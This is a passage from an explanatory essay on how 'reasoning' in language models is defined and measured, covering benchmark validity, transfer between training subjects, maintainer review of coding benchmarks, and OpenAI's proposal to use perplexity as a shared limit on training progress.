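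1. Researchers list the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. They also state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, it should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. They build a test for each task and check that it agrees with other tests of the same task.
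3. They combine the results into a weighted reasoning score and see whether its correlations across models match the predictions.
4. If the correlations don't match, they revise the tests, the network or both.

A mathematics score alone does not stand for reasoning in general, because it covers only some of the tasks that require reasoning. Adding science and coding scores would cover more of those tasks, but not all of them.

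The problem of size and date also affects the third step. When nearly every test correlates with every other, a reasoning score will probably correlate with an emotional intelligence score too, even if both tests are good. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first, but here the cause may be the mix of old and new models. Researchers wouldn't learn much from a failed prediction unless they compared models of similar strength or adjusted for size and date.

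Freiesleben takes the network from research on people, because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, but accepts that the right network for language models may be different. This is a sensible starting point, but researchers who can revise both the tests and the network could eventually make almost any scores fit, so they should commit to their predictions before seeing the results.

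The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, which Freiesleben describes and rejects for language models. For Borsboom, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Bathroom scales meet this standard because people have weight and a heavier person gets a higher reading. Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that expected correlations with other measurements can't replace this causal link, "no matter what their size."

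Under this account, whether a technical test measures reasoning depends on what causes the differences between models' scores. If one model beats another at mathematics only because it was trained on more contest problems, the test has measured that extra training, even if its results correlate with those of every other reasoning test.

Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that we associate with it. Researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. If Borsboom's standard rules out measurement until they find more, Freiesleben considers it too restrictive, since talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do. (A third account asks only whether the evidence justifies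 a particular use of a score.)

Freiesleben's approach is more practical for now, but Borsboom's standard shows that the factor studies lack experimental evidence, since they only record differences between finished models.

### Whether training on one subject helps with others

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of those abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as limited evidence for the contingent world.

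Training experiments give a more direct test. If a model trains only on mathematics and then gets better at planning or law, the subjects must have something in common.

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 reasoning models with downloadable weights, all strong at mathematics. Besides mathematics, the tests covered science questions, coding, agent planning, logical deduction, conversation and following instructions. Gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects in only some of the models, so a high mathematics score is not enough to predict improvement elsewhere. But the models had different developers and training, so comparing them can't show why some gains spread.

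*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, using reinforcement learning, and compared the results:

| Test | Effect of training on the other subjects |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Clear improvement, whichever subject they used |
| Science | Some improvement |
| Logic | Little effect |
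| Puzzles | Little effect |

This is a problem for using mathematics scores to stand for reasoning in general. Mathematics was the easiest score to raise by training on something else, while logic improved mainly when the model practised logic, so a developer who saw only the mathematics score rise would learn very little about the model's logic. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training text, and any practice at working through problems helped it use what it had learned.

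Skills can transfer unevenly even between mathematics and coding. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics answers made the models better at choosing code, but training on code helped only slightly with mathematics. The researchers suggest that the rewards for code were less reliable, because a faulty program can pass a short set of tests and a correct one can fail because of its formatting. If so, part of the imbalance comes from unreliable grading rather than a difference between mathematical and programming ability.

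In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* described transfer to other tasks as still "actively debated". The researchers trained one Qwen and one Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They tested the models on mathematics, code, knowledge, planning and general abilities, and argue that the seemingly contradictory findings on transfer can be reconciled.

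These controlled experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The leading commercial models are much larger and train on many subjects at once. Their gains may carry over more widely to other subjects, or their developers may have trained them on more subjects. None of the four studies has a separate category for law, moral reasoning or causal reasoning, so they provide little evidence on the subjects that technical tests most obviously leave out.

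### Reasoning without an answer key

Many important questions have no agreed answer. Good judges can disagree about which precedent fits a new case, and historians about what caused a war. People can also disagree about whether a lie was justified, or how a family should arrange care for an elderly parent.

When a question has no answer key, testers often substitute a related question that has one. A multiple-choice law question can check whether a model knows a rule and can apply it to simple facts, but not whether it can argue a case in which two rules conflict. A program can check whether a plan for stacking blocks works, but not whether a plan for reopening a school is wise. Testers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, though one correct forecast may be luck.

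Another method is to treat most people's answer as the correct one. The causal judgement questions in BIG-Bench Hard ask how a typical person would answer. They measure agreement with ordinary opinion, which is useful for predicting what people will think. But a model would lose marks if its answer corrected a mistake in the common view.

Researchers can also test whether a model's answers fit together. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Psychometrics* for psychological reasoning, the ability to understand and predict thoughts, feelings and behaviour. They gave four models a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, with statements such as "It is easy to understand product recommendations." To get varied responses, they started each run with a random answer to a random item and had the model answer the rest in light of the answers so far. They checked whether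 related items received related answers, and whether opinions about the recommendations predicted the intention to buy, as they do in people.

The answers generally passed, although Llama 2's answers to related items didn't agree closely enough. But a model could pass by imitating how survey answers usually go together, without working out what any particular customer thinks. The models tested, including GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so the study is useful mainly as an example of the method.

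The remaining option is marking by people or by another model, which suits open questions best but is expensive. A law firm could have experienced lawyers grade written arguments from models of similar age and size, without knowing who wrote them, and check whether the grades correlate with the models' mathematics scores. This would be much more informative than another correlation between technical tests.

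The lack of an answer key also affects training, because models are trained most on subjects that a program can mark. Technical benchmarks therefore over-represent the kinds of reasoning that models have been trained on. If gains in these subjects transfer poorly to others, the scores will overstate how well a model reasons about everything else. They could also understate its ability in a particular subject. A model trained on a great deal of case law may argue legal questions better than its mathematics score suggests, and a release table made up of technical tests would not show this.

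## Precise definitions against useful measures

The most precise definitions of reasoning are hard to apply. Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning with equations, but nobody outside a lab can check whether a commercial model satisfies them. Easier tests, such as final-answer accuracy, rest on looser definitions. Anyone can calculate a model's final-answer accuracy in an afternoon, but people disagree about what it measures. A researcher who wants to explain how models work will probably weigh precision against ease of use differently from a company that wants to buy one.

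### The case for ignoring the name

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the argument over definitions is a distraction. He told Quanta Magazine that the company wants models that solve important problems and speed up science. He said it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to discount their abilities because of how they work.

Melanie Mitchell is much more critical of claims about AI reasoning than Bubeck is, but one of her examples helps his case. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, relies on extremely complex statistical associations. Nobody knows what they are, but they seem to work. Biologists can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction, so they can use AlphaFold without deciding whether it reasons about chemistry.

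The comparison fails when nobody can check the answer, which is why Mitchell worries about models that are right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model correctly predicts the outcome of 95 out of 100 contract disputes that courts have already decided, and a lawyer wants a prediction for a new one. The model's record is a good guide to the new dispute if it works from the terms of the contract, but almost worthless if it recognises published cases.

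A long record of success can partly make up for not knowing the process. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone found out how it works, but they could see whether a patient's fever fell. Bubeck's argument is similarly strong for proofs and programs, which can be checked, and much weaker for a legal opinion or a 20-year forecast.

### Wishful mnemonics

Names can also mislead the people who choose them. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what needs to be proved. He advised calling it something like G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements part of understanding.

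The same exercise works on reasoning models. If OpenAI had called its hidden text "G0034 tokens", its charts would still show that o1 became more accurate when it generated more of them. But nobody would conclude from the charts alone that o1 thinks before it answers. That claim would need separate evidence, such as experiments that test whether changing a step changes the answer.

Subbarao Kambhampati thinks the familiar words have done harm. He told Quanta Magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory", and compared taking the meaning of reasoning traces seriously to believing in the ether. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for AI, had a more practical concern, that researchers who assume useful intermediate text has to look like human thought may never try other kinds of text that would work better.

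The usual reply is that researchers need a name for something while they find out what it is. The magazine's essay suggests that new research probably needs some wishful thinking to get started, and compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", a word that doesn't mislead anyone about how a car works. But engineers can use "horsepower" without reference to horses because one horsepower is defined as 550 foot-pounds of work per second, while "reasoning" has no agreed unit or test to replace its everyday meaning.

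Temperature is a better example for defenders of loose terms. People built thermometers long before physicists could explain heat, and the measurements helped them find the explanation. Similarly, the loose idea that a model should work through a problem before answering led from a prompting trick in 2022 to o1 in 2024, without an agreed theory of reasoning. This is a good reason to use the word "reasoning" to suggest experiments, but it doesn't justify using the word as a finding.

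### Three claims from one score

Researchers can use a score without first settling what reasoning is. The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 that people should validate interpretations and uses of a score, and Michael Kane later refined the idea. Timo Freiesleben describes this inferential account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Under it, researchers judge whether the evidence and background assumptions justify what someone concludes from the score, without having to decide whether the test captures some real inner property. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using the score in that judgment.

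A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions on a new mathematics contest correctly. People might draw any of these conclusions:

- "It solves competition problems." The questions have to be representative of such problems and new to the model. The answer key has to be right, and there have to be enough questions to make luck an unlikely explanation.
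- "It will help with research." Models with higher contest scores have to produce more work that specialists accept, after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting it.
- "It reasons." Someone has to define reasoning, show that the contest covers enough of it, and rule out other explanations for the score, such as recall.

GPQA Diamond scores are imprecise because the benchmark has only 198 questions. A score of 77% has a 95% margin of error of about six points. Epoch AI ran an open model on the benchmark with several prompts and settings and got scores from 74% to 80%, no more variation than chance would produce.

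The set-up matters more for agent tasks. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on another agent test depending on which programming interface the tester used. A claim that a model "fixes 70% of bugs" therefore applies to the model in one set-up, and a customer with a different set-up may get a different result.

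The second claim mainly requires criterion validity, or agreement with a trusted outside measure. Freiesleben gives the example of a buyer who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. The buyer first needs evidence that models with higher scores fill in tax forms better.

Whether a model reasons is a separate question from whether it is useful. A search engine helps with research, though few people would say it reasons. A brilliant contest mathematician may be of little use in a chemistry laboratory. Someone who wants to know whether a model will be useful can therefore test that directly, without deciding whether it reasons.

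Critics of the inferential account object that it makes validity too broad, because it mixes the quality of a measurement with the ethics of using it. More importantly for this dispute, Freiesleben objects that the account offers little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about abstract properties usually need a theory of how those properties relate to others. So the inferential account helps a lot with the first two claims but much less with "it reasons", where the main problem is the missing definition.

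### Whether scores predict work that people accept

Coding offers some of the best evidence on the second kind of claim, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified counts a change as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks anything else.

In research published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 written by people, without being told which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, perhaps because standards differ from one maintainer to another. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

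Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

The study shows that passing the tests can be a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept the code. It doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after criticism. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, and current models may do much better.

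OpenAI warns that automatic tests taken from real projects can also reject different but correct solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare on SWE-bench Verified, where people had screened the tests. When the maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, they found a valid change for only one problem.

In an earlier experiment, respectable benchmark scores did not predict a practical benefit. Open-source developers who used AI in early 2025 worked more slowly than they did without it, although the best models of the time could fix 40–52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the result doesn't show how useful they are now.

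METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can handle, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. In METR's report on the results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly overall but were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

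In one of the judgement tasks, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It would help to know how often METR's own researchers produce a design their colleagues find useful, since most first ideas in research are poor. Still, these results are a good reason not to infer sound research judgement from a high coding score.

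Models can lack this judgement and still greatly speed up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

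This is closer than any contest score to the evidence needed to support the claim "will help with research", but it has two weaknesses. Part of the evidence is progress on a capabilities index, which combines benchmark scores, so the study partly uses benchmarks to validate benchmarks. Outsiders also can't check the study properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

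### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A precise definition does not solve the problem of validity either. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which has an exact formula, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a text one token at a time and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

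loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text, its average loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

OpenAI measures a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning, on private code kept out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematics problems once it fell to about 0.76. Under the proposed scheme, labs would agree not to pass a set limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

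The measure needs no answer key or human marker, and it can't saturate as an exam does when every model gets full marks. It can also reveal changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that.

In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training (Kaplan, 2026). But loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning.

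Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, show how much this leaves out. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but only o1 is a reasoning model. Perplexity therefore can't detect the training that led OpenAI to use the word "reasoning". GPT-4.5 also scores better than o3 on perplexity, although o3 is much more capable according to the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that time doesn't show up in the loss.

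Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap for models with downloadable weights. Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release dates. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to closed models, especially once labs were working under a limit.

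Perplexity and accuracy can also rank two models differently, even when both models come from the same stage of training. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to get a better (lower) perplexity. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets eight right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%. The second gets nine right but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9%. The second is more accurate, but its one mistake raises its perplexity to 2.00, compared with 1.69 for the first.

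### How a limit invites gaming

How people game a measure depends on what it is used for. A company that advertises its model's perplexity wants a low number, but one that has promised to stay above a limit wants a high one. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how easy it could be to raise perplexity. If a model assigned zero probability to the letter Z, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, though it could be as capable as any other model. Labs might find subtler ways to do the same thing.

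According to oaoage, Kaplan also warned that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so only the trends are comparable between labs, and outsiders can't easily check the losses or the trends.

Labs could also obey the limit and still defeat its purpose. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan worries a limit on the first stage of training would push labs to expand reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that labs could use the wait to find better training methods.

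Perplexity still measures exactly how well a model predicts a particular text, and people have good grounds for using it to track the first stage of training within one company. Using it to draw conclusions about the limits of what AI systems can do requires a further inference, from prediction to capability, and the evidence for that inference is much weaker. The same problem arises when people infer that a model reasons because its answers match a benchmark's answer key.

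### What each definition is good for

People who write rules need a definition that still works when companies try to get around it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say such a definition should withstand attempts to relabel activities and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it applies. They note that the simplest solution would be to count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, but this would also restrict its safety research.

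Defining reasoning involves a compromise similar to the one in measuring the use of computing power. Counting tokens is simple, and experts would agree on the count. But the count includes useless filler, so a rule or contract that rewarded "reasoning" in this sense would be very easy to exploit. A stricter definition would exclude the filler but would be harder to apply to a model whose steps are hidden.

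The best definition therefore depends on the decision it will inform, and especially on whether anyone can check the answer before acting on it. The table compares the four definitions on these points.

| Reasoning as | How precise it is | Whether outsiders can apply it to closed models | How easy it is to game | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ability judged by results | Loose, since researchers disagree about which tasks to include | Yes, by asking questions | Easy with public questions, harder with private and varied ones | Choosing a model for work that people can check |
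| Steps before the answer | Exact if any token counts, less so if the steps must form a search | Partly, since customers can see token counts but not the raw steps | Very easy, by writing more tokens | Setting budgets for time and computation |
| A valid process | Exact, once someone has named the rules | Rarely, except by checking working that the model is willing to show | Hard if a program checks every step | Relying on answers that nobody can check in time |
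| Success on unfamiliar problems | Exact in Chollet's formula, which nobody can calculate for a real model | Partly, since they can invent problems but can't inspect the training data | Fairly easy, by practising on similar problems | Judging how a model may cope with new kinds of work |
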